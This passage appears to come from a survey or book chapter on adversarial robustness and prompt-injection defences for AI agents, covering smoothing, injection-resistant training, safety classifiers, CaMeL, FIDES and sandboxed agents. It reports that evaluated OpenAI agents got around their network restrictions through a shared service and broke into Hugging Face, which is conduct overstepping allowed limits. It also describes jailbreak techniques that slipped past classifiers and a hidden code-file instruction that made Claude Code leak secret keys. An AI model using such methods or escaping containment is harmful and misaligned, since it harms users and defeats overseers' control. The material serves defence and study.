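*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It generally excludes models with random behaviour or useless gradients, for the reasons given earlier. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the goal is to list the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each model.

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. An $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The 2020 figure and the one for the model by Mądry and colleagues come from an early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard. The others come from RobustBench's tables as of May 2026, whose newest models date from 2024.

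| Dataset and $L_\infty$ limit | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best in the 2026 tables | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best in the 2026 tables | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended, smaller network | 76.52% | 0.00% |
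| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best in the 2026 tables | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Adversarial training works within its limit, since an undefended model classifies no images correctly under the same attack. But the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on more than a quarter of the images, and the record rose by only about 8 percentage points between 2020 and 2024. The record could be slightly higher, because Bunzel gives 75.28% for a model that RobustBench lists at 73.10%.

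Robustness to changes within the limit doesn't always carry over to other changes. Croce's team tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained models labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable example, because adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of image damage in that test set, but a company that expected fog would still be better off with the undefended model.

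### A guarantee within a radius

A better attack could lower any of these scores. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain distance. The defender adds random noise to an image many times, asks the model to label each noisy copy, and takes the most frequent label. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

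$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big[f(x+\nu) = c\big], \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $f$ is the ordinary model, $c$ runs over the possible labels, and $\nu$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same label after any change whose $L_2$ size is below

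$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because such a variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of cases.

The proof relies on the fact that a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. A change of size $r$ can lower the leading label's probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. It can raise the runner-up's to no more than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. The leading label therefore stays ahead as long as

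$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma} > \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{r}{\sigma}$$

and solving for $r$ gives the formula for $R$.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, and the noisy copies get the leading label 90% of the time and the runner-up 10% of the time. Then $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$. In the 28-by-28 greyscale image from the earlier comparison of norms, changing every pixel by 0.02 has an $L_2$ size of 0.56, which is within the guarantee. Turning one black pixel white has size 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, though the label may well stay the same.

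With the same noise, the model would have to assign the leading label to about 97.7% of the copies to cover a change of size 1. More noise would also increase $R$ if the probabilities stayed the same, but the leading label's probability usually falls because the model is less accurate on noisier images.

The defender has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is above 93.3%, which limits $R$ to about 0.75. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the limit rises to about 1.6, but the model has to run a hundred times as often for each image.

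Within the radius, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every parameter and uses a method that nobody has invented yet. But it guarantees only that the label stays the same, and that label may be wrong. A deployed system would still need a reason to believe that attackers will stay within $R$, a rule for images with a very small radius, and software that sends every image to the smoothed model. A cropped video, like the pirate's in the boxing example, is far outside the radius. Text needs a different kind of noise and a separate proof, because adding 0.02 to a word is meaningless.

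### Teaching a language model whose instructions count

Injected text has no natural size limit, so language-model developers need a different rule for the model to learn. One approach, called an instruction hierarchy, ranks instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's, then any in an email, web page or tool output. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. OpenAI trained its freely available model GPT-OSS-20B this way.

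Training against prompt injection teaches a harder skill than refusal. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing to answer. But if an invoice email contains an injection, the mail assistant has to ignore the instruction and still read the invoice. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe several ways to train this:

- StruQ trains the model to imitate the actions it would take if the data were clean.
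- SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign train it to prefer responses that serve the user over responses that serve the attacker.
- SecOPD has a teacher model read the clean data and guide a student model that reads the contaminated version.
- Reinforcement learning lets the agent act, and rewards it if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

All of these defences depend on the attacks used in training. The first three named here used ready-made or hand-designed injections, but developers increasingly use programs that generate thousands of new ones.

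### When more attacks add little

He and colleagues tested whether a program that finds more successful attacks also produces better training data. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the same small agents on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. Unlike Mądry's loop, this procedure completes all the attacks on the original model before training begins.

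On the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked 68.75% of the practice tasks at least once and RL-Hammer hijacked 33.39%. The team then retrained the model on each collection, either by having it imitate clean behaviour or by reinforcement learning, and did the same with Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the retrained agents on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table shows how many of those tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column is for the team's own attack program, which rewards variety.

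| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| *Attacks collected on Qwen3-4B* | *4,282* | *7,132* | *8,299* |
| *Attacks collected on Llama 3.1 8B* | *1,671* | *1,783* | *2,112* |

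PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four setups. Two of those differences were only one task and two tasks, so most of the evidence comes from the first row. The two collections for Llama were almost the same size. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

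PIPETTE's collections were the largest and gave the best results, so size itself did no harm. He et al. suspect that the other two programs kept reusing a few tricks. Both have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its program satisfied this mechanism by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To measure variety, the team had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, for example by claiming that the user's task was already finished or by presenting the attacker's task as an item on a to-do list. Software reduced these descriptions to a small set of recurring techniques. A second language model then scored how well the known techniques explained attacks from an outside collection. For both older programs, this score stopped rising early in training, which would happen if they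 were repeating the same techniques. The researchers have not checked the scores against human judgement, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

PIPETTE gives its attack program an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the injection works and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is the share of the injection, from 0 to 1, that the known techniques explain. A reworded copy of an old attack earns almost nothing, and neither does novel nonsense that fails.

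Another goal of the training is to preserve the agent's usefulness. If the only reward is for finishing the user's task safely, an agent that gives up gets the same zero reward as one that obeys the attacker. Imitation training with RL-Hammer's collection cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 40% to 15%.

PIPETTE trains the agent to check whether the latest text contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's goal. Training also gives an extra reward for each word of the agent's output that would be more likely after a hint to ignore the injection than after a hint to obey it. Llama trained this way completed 41% of ordinary tasks, about the same as before.

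The complete method did much better than earlier training in the team's strongest test. In that test, a language model with 4 billion parameters rewrote each injection up to 248 times, stopping at the first success.

| Model | No added training | Earlier training defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
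| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 92.5% (built-in hierarchy) | 10.0% |

These are shares of the same 40 tasks, so 10% means four tasks. A persistent attacker hijacked 37 of the 40 despite the built-in hierarchy. The figure for Meta-SecAlign is much lower than the 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured with a search attack, but the models and tasks differed, and Nasr's attacker was the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B also completes few tasks of any kind, so some injections may have failed because the agent could not carry them out.

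PIPETTE has not yet been tested against an attacker of that strength. The search attacks used to test it adapted to the agent's responses, but they had no instructions based on how PIPETTE works. Twelve earlier defences also looked good until somebody designed attacks specifically for them.

### Filters for questions and answers

Developers also use separate classifiers to protect a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier examines the user's input and another checks the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic trained both classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

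*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past safety classifiers. In one, the user scattered pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, such as computer code, and asked the model to reassemble it. In the other, the model answered in riddles or code words that looked harmless unless read alongside the question. These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, one cut the model's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

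The new system evaluates the answer together with the question. Its first stage, a linear probe, needs very little extra computation because it checks for harmful content using signals the guarded model already computes. The probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a second classifier, and the system then decided using a weighted combination of the two scores. This system adds only 3.5% as much computation as the earlier design did. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

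Anthropic tested four versions in a bounty programme, in which human attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 attempts |
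|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Two stages with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets all eight questions answered at that level of detail. This human test was much larger than the one by Nasr and colleagues, though on a narrower subject. The final system's lead over the others is uncertain because it rests on a single flaw. If flaws turn up at random, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.03 per thousand, a range that includes the rates for all four systems. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

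Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe either. A few experts outside the programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. So a bounty programme can miss a universal jailbreak even with hundreds of thousands of attempts.

### Low failure rates and repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for 100 injected emails has a general form. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

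$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Lowering $p$ to 0.1% reduces the chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it to 63% again. Emails cost little to send, so a fraudster could send the same injection to mail assistants at 1,000 companies. Partly for this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a robust model can reduce what other defences have to handle, but that security must not rely on it alone. Developers therefore also enforce rules outside the model.

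Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attack always works on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, repeating it on the same task achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each response may improve with every attempt. PIPETTE's results can't come from an independent 1% chance per attempt, because 248 such attempts on each task would have hijacked about 37 of the 40 tasks, but the attack on Qwen3.6 27B hijacked two. A published rate therefore means little unless readers know whether it is for one attempt or for many attempts on one target.

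Attempts also cost money. At the $50 an hour assumed earlier for the fraudster, the 1,736 hours spent attacking Anthropic's final system would cost about $87,000 for one high-risk flaw. The person who found it needed only about 30 hours, or $1,500, but nobody could know in advance who would succeed. The cost of searching favours the defender only until the finder publishes the jailbreak, after which others can use it for free. The provider may also notice failed attempts, and can keep $n$ small by limiting queries or closing accounts.

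How much it helps to lower $p$, the chance that an attack attempt succeeds, depends on what a successful attack does. If the first success gives away the payroll password, the company cares about the chance of at least one. Halving $p$ from 1% to 0.5% lowers that chance from 63% to 39% over 100 attempts, but over 1,000 attempts it stays above 99%. If each success does a small, separate amount of damage $D$, as with spam or abusive posts, the expected total over $n$ attempts is $n\,p\,D$, so halving $p$ halves the expected damage for any number of attempts.

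Suppose a spammer pays $100 to send a million messages and earns a tenth of a cent for each one that arrives. If the filter lets 20% through, the spammer takes in $200 and makes a profit. If it lets 5% through, the spammer takes in $50 and loses money, even though 50,000 messages still arrive.

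## Limiting the harm a deceived model can do

The damage from a successful prompt injection depends on what the deceived model has permission to do. An attacker who takes control of a company's mail assistant gains very little if the assistant can only sort messages into folders, but even a rare success could do serious harm if it can open every file and write to anyone. Security engineers assume that an attacker will eventually deceive the model, so they design the rest of the system to limit the damage.

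### Rules enforced outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for this approach. Its authors, who have worked on operating systems, networks and formal verification as well as adversarial machine learning, want designers to treat the model as an untrusted component. Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether the program has permission, however harmless it looks.

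An agent's requests would go through a similar check against a policy set by a user, an administrator or a developer. Nothing the agent reads on a web page could expand what that policy allows. Because the check depends only on the request, it would also stop forbidden actions caused by ordinary model errors.

The paper applies five principles to eleven published attacks on real products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and several coding agents. The last column gives the number of attacks that violated each principle, according to the paper's table.

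| Principle | What it requires | Attacks, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data must not reach places where the policy forbids it, even if the component that read the data had permission to read it | 11 |
| Least privilege | A component gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers can't alter the trusted computing base, which includes the policy | 2 |
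| Allowance for human error | The design takes account of people who approve requests they don't understand or write policies that are too loose | 2 |

One of the attacks targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it could run one common network command without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys on the developer's machine and leak them through that command. The paper counts this as a failure of least privilege, because the agent didn't need such free use of every command at all times, and of information flow, because nothing prevented the keys from reaching an unknown server.

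The counts involve a fair amount of judgement. The Claude Code attack could also count against complete mediation, because one route bypassed the approval step. The paper's text and table disagree about two other attacks, and following the text would raise the counts to seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for tamper resistance. The count of eleven out of eleven for information flow is unsurprising, because an indirect injection almost by definition lets untrusted data influence an action.

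Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site is listed among the paper's affiliations. The attacks are demonstrations by researchers, not a random sample, so they show that old principles fit a range of attacks on agents but not what share of attacks the principles would prevent.

### A hidden instruction meets three controls

Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to summarise this week's supplier messages and send the summary to her manager. One message contains a hidden instruction to forward last month's invoices to the supplier who wrote it. The model is deceived and tries to comply.

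Least privilege can stop this attack at the start. The task requires permission only to read the supplier messages and to send one email to the manager. If the assistant has only those permissions, it can't open the invoices, and the attack fails even though the model obeyed the attacker. But if the employee had asked the assistant to check the messages against the invoices, it would need permission to open the invoices too.

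In that case, the reference monitor is the next obstacle. If the policy allows attachments only to company addresses, the monitor rejects the request without needing to detect the deception. The monitor can't help if the attacker finds a route it doesn't cover, such as the calendar invitation in the earlier example, or if the rule is too loose. For example, an assistant that answers suppliers needs permission to write to them, and here the attacker is a supplier.

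Information flow control deals with this case by recording where data came from and who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. When software combines data $x$ and $y$ to produce $z$, the new label is the join of the old ones:

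$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The join of two integrity labels is untrusted if either label is untrusted. The join of two confidentiality labels is the set of people who may read both inputs. If the employee, manager and accountant may read the invoices, and the employee, manager and supplier may read the supplier's message, then only the employee and manager may read a text based on both.

The policy can use these labels in two rules. A permitted-reader rule lets information out only if every recipient may read it, so the supplier can't receive the invoices. This limits what the attacker can steal but doesn't prevent the injection. A trusted-action rule lets the assistant take a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if the decision was based on trusted data. This rule blocks the forwarding request because the model made it after reading a stranger's message.

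The trusted-action rule also blocks the summary, because the model has already read the same untrusted message by the time it tries to send the summary to the manager. The rule would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing its job.

### Planning before reading

One solution is to decide on the email to the manager before any model with access to tools reads the supplier's message. CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, works this way. It would handle the employee's request in four steps:

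1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the supplier messages, has them summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the messages in a variable, and the planning model never sees their contents.
3. A second model reads the messages and writes the summary. This model is quarantined, meaning that it has no tools. The hidden instruction may deceive it, but it can only return text.
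4. The interpreter tracks which data the summary came from, and checks the policy before it sends anything.

The program has no step that forwards invoices, and the hidden instruction can't add one.

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with prepared statements, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that instructions and data reach it as a single stream of tokens, or word fragments. Developers can mark the boundary between the two, but persistent attackers have got past the markings.

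A rule that a model must never follow instructions it finds in data would be too strict, because an agent may have to follow the manual of the software it is using. CaMeL gives instructions and data to two different models, so that no single model has to separate them.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), including Debenedetti, describe six designs, one of which is CaMeL's approach. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably secure with current language models, so developers should build agents that can do less. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

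| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside data, but the agent loses most of its flexibility |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of actions before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a malicious file accepted as an invoice |
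| Dual model | A model with tools directs a quarantined model that reads the data | Corrupt the text that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the content of a planned email |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

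Context minimisation is for cases where the user may be the attacker. For example, a customer might ask for a quote on a car and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. If the software turns the customer's message into a database search and then deletes the message, the model that writes the quote never sees the instruction.

The mail assistant's remaining weakness is the content of the emails it sends. Suppose the employee asks it to answer a supplier's question using information from recent messages. The plan includes a search and a reply, both of which the employee wanted, but the hidden text could cause the quarantined model to put confidential details in the reply, perhaps in invisible characters. Preventing this leak requires a rule about who may read the details, in addition to a fixed plan.

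A developer can also remove a capability. Kim and colleagues compare agents on seven dimensions, including how much untrusted data they read, how sensitive the data they can access is, and which actions they can take. If an assistant reads email from strangers and can see invoices but can't send anything, it can't email the invoices to an attacker. The developer still has to check its answers, because a link or image in them can carry data to an outside server when the user's software loads it.

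### Letting the planner look

A plan made before reading any data is unsuitable for some tasks, such as creating a calendar event only if one of the employee's last three emails requests a meeting. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES, which Costa's team built at Microsoft, lets the planning model look at the data, but looking restricts what the model can do afterwards.

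FIDES hides a piece of data in a variable only if showing it to the planning model would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or a quarantined model without opening it. If the planner opens it, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the trusted-action rule blocks consequential actions.

For the meeting request, the planner can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no. If the planner reads a yes, it has the quarantined model copy the details into a second variable for the calendar tool. A choice among $m$ options carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. An attacker can still cause the wrong answer or supply a false date, but one bit cannot carry a new instruction. The policy can therefore treat such answers as safe enough to act on.

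Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The test did not include the restricted answers. In the table, the ordinary agent reads everything directly, and the checks enforce rules based on the labels. The last four columns show the share of tasks completed with no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
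|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, without checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros mean that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's own scoring counted 20 successful attacks against the ordinary agent with checks and three against FIDES with checks. The researchers excluded these after examining them, because the policy had blocked the action, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had only altered text. A company might well object to altered text in a message to a customer.

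Costa's team also had knowledge that a company wouldn't have when labelling the data: they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. In a real mailbox, somebody has to decide which fields an attacker could write to, and an attacker could exploit any that were wrongly marked as trusted. If the labels are right, the trusted-action rule applies however the injection is worded. The search attacks that defeated twelve model-level defences worked by finding better wording, so they would not get past this rule.

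FIDES tracks the data that an agent passes on, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour. Its designers accept this further gap. If the agent writes to a supplier only when an invoice is overdue, the supplier learns something from receiving a message, whatever it says. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding the agent almost any visible action after it reads something secret.

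Averaged over the four environments, FIDES with checks completed only 50% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without checks. The paper's summary reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, this lead grew to 16%, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Part of the drop in completed tasks therefore came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as mixing up the names of variables.

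A better model can't recover all of the lost performance, because in about 43% of the banking and messaging tasks the right action depends on the content of the data. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

In one test, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged the transactions by their amounts, without opening the untrusted descriptions, and changed the password. This complied with the policy, but a careful person would have wanted to read the descriptions before deciding.

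### When to ask a person

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, report that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair because the undefended agent in these tests acts without anyone's permission, while real products ask for it. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor can use read-only tools on its own but needs the user's approval for other tools. An agent with information flow control can act without asking whenever an action clearly complies with the policy.

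They therefore measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals:

$$\mathrm{TCR}@k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

When $k$ is zero, the agent works without human approvals, and when $k$ has no limit, a person can approve everything that the policy would otherwise block. Earlier papers measured the defended agent at $k=0$ and compared it with an undefended agent that in effect had unlimited approvals. Under the new measure, even basic information flow control reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, without reducing the number of tasks completed.

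PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES, gives the planning model information about the labels and the policy. The planner has to give a justification before it opens untrusted data. It can also ask the user to endorse a message, and the endorsement changes the message's label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

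These measurements assume no attack and a person who approves every necessary action. They don't test whether users would notice a malicious request. Endorsement could make a mistake more harmful, because a user who endorses an email with hidden text has approved whatever the agent does with that text. But people who see fewer questions may read them more carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that even vigilant reviewers can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

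### Agents as operating systems

CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA are research systems with results on benchmarks. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) instead examines agents that people already install on their own machines. It compares the language model to an untrusted user and the software that runs the agent to the kernel. Tools are like system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel, and the model's context, all the text it is currently working with, is like memory.

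An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so one program can't normally read or change another's data. None of the agents in the study isolates its tools this way. Each tool's output goes into a shared context, where it can influence how the model uses the next tool. Pirch's team suggests giving each tool only the data it needs, with explicit channels for input and output.

In May 2026, researchers tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents. In most of these attacks, someone who could message the agent simply asked it to do something harmful, such as reveal another user's secret. In the others, the attacker supplied a malicious skill, an add-on that teaches the agent a new task. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

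| Agent | Main design goal | Attacks succeeded | Attacks failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | Running OpenClaw inside a restricted environment | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A small, readable program | 7 | 8 | 1 |

As many attacks succeeded against IronClaw, the agent designed for security, as against Nanobot. Four other attacks didn't apply to IronClaw because it lacked the relevant features. Nanobot did well partly because the researchers switched on its sandbox, as its documentation recommends. The sandbox is off by default, so some users probably run Nanobot without it.

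Sandboxing worked well where developers had applied it thoroughly. Nanobot's sandbox stopped all five attacks aimed at the agent's own code, settings and stored secrets, while IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one through because of a small mistake. In all four agents, an attacker could obtain another user's data and make the agent send unsolicited messages. The developers had no protection against either attack.

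Most of these tests used the freely available model Qwen3.5. Pirch and colleagues repeated them on two of the agents with other models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, six attacks succeeded on IronClaw instead of seven, and five succeeded on OpenClaw instead of 16. The IronClaw result supports the researchers' conclusion that the choice of model made little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. But on OpenClaw, the agent with the weakest protections, GPT-5.5's refusals prevented a lot of harm, at least against simple attacks. A determined attacker would probably do better, because the researchers did little to adapt the attacks to the new model.

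Commercial coding agents have also adopted some of these controls. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Claude Code combines permission rules with a model that assesses each action, and users can add a sandbox enforced by the operating system. These measures fall well short of tracking all data from source to destination.

### Writing a policy for any task

A reference monitor's effectiveness depends on its policy, and policies for agents are hard to write. A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs in advance. The mail assistant, however, gets a new task with each request and may need another file halfway through. A policy broad enough for every task would violate least privilege, while a narrow one would keep blocking legitimate work.

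Employees and managers state rules in ordinary language, such as "Do not share sensitive data", but a program needs a definition of "sensitive" to enforce that rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes software that translates such rules into a formal policy. The translation is correct if the rule and the policy give the same decision in every situation the agent could encounter. No program can check this with certainty, because the original wording is ambiguous.

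If a developer has a language model write the policy or act as the reference monitor, the trusted computing base includes another model that an attacker might deceive. The paper calls for software to verify any policy that a model proposes, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do this for open-ended tasks.

Even a clear policy can be hard to enforce. The company's rule might be about invoices, but the monitor receives requests to read a file, run a command or open a web address. If the assistant copies an invoice into a file called "notes", a rule based on file names no longer protects the contents. Labels attached to the data would carry over to the new file if every tool preserved them.

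Labeling data creates a problem that engineers call label explosion. Nobody can be certain which parts of its input a language model used, so the safe assumption is that it used all of them. Each output then inherits every restriction on everything the model has read. After an hour of work, nearly all the assistant's notes might be labeled untrusted and readable only by its owner.

Researchers have suggested estimating how much each source influenced an output, for example by removing the source and seeing whether the agent still chooses the same action. An estimate would give a weaker guarantee than a strict label. Costa and colleagues cite an alternative that identifies the messages that seem to matter, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The other messages can't have contributed to the new answer, so their labels don't apply to it.

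A digital signature shows which supplier a document came from, which can help in deciding how far to trust it, but the supplier may still be dishonest or the contents wrong.

### False data without an instruction

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection, and their examples include harmful software packages and false values in financial transactions. Suppose the employee has asked the mail assistant to prepare payments for new invoices, and a fraudster sends it an invoice that looks genuine but lists the fraudster's bank account number. The assistant follows her request exactly and prepares a payment to the fraudster.

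Separating instructions from data does not prevent this, because the invoice contains only data. A policy could require the account number to come from a trusted source, such as the company's list of approved suppliers. FIDES supports such rules for individual parts of an action, so a policy can require a trusted recipient but allow a message based on untrusted text. The payment rule would stop the fraudster, but it would also block the first payment to any new supplier until someone added the account to the list. People who process invoices by hand face the same risk, and a company can handle it in both cases by phoning the supplier on a known number before paying.

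### Whether containment can hold

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model's reading of an ambiguous request shouldn't be the only thing that authorises an action. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs, and attackers have beaten a model and its guard together by preparing a separate attack on each. The paper is responding to critics of the systems approach, who say that robust models and filters may be enough because they can prevent many attacks, while controls outside the model take work to build, slow the agent down and make it less useful.

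The argument for an independent check is strong when a model can make payments or delete files. It is weaker for an assistant that only drafts text for its user, because little can go wrong before a person reads the draft. The paper proposes that models plan and other software authorises protected actions.

A more worrying objection is that highly capable agents will find flaws in the software that confines them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation used a shared service to get around their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The position paper attributes this to restrictions that covered direct connections but not the indirect route through the shared service. According to the paper, this gap violated the principles of complete mediation, least privilege and secure information flow. It concludes that containment has to cover shared services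 and indirect routes, and acknowledges that this is difficult to build and test.

They also argue that explicit policies are easier to improve than models. An engineer can read a rule, compare the software with it and find out why the monitor allowed an action. If the engineer only removes a permission, everything the policy already forbade remains forbidden. Retraining a model, by contrast, can fix one weakness and create another.

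This reply has its own weakness, because if every escape counts as evidence that somebody applied the principles incompletely, no escape can count against the principles. It would be more useful to know whether organisations can apply them completely enough to confine a capable agent with the money and effort they are willing to spend. The tests by Pirch and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, since small mistakes undermined two of the sandboxes even against simple attacks. Engineers who share that doubt can keep the most valuable files and passwords off any machine the agent can reach, so that it has less to steal if it escapes.

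## Detecting attacks and repairing flaws after release

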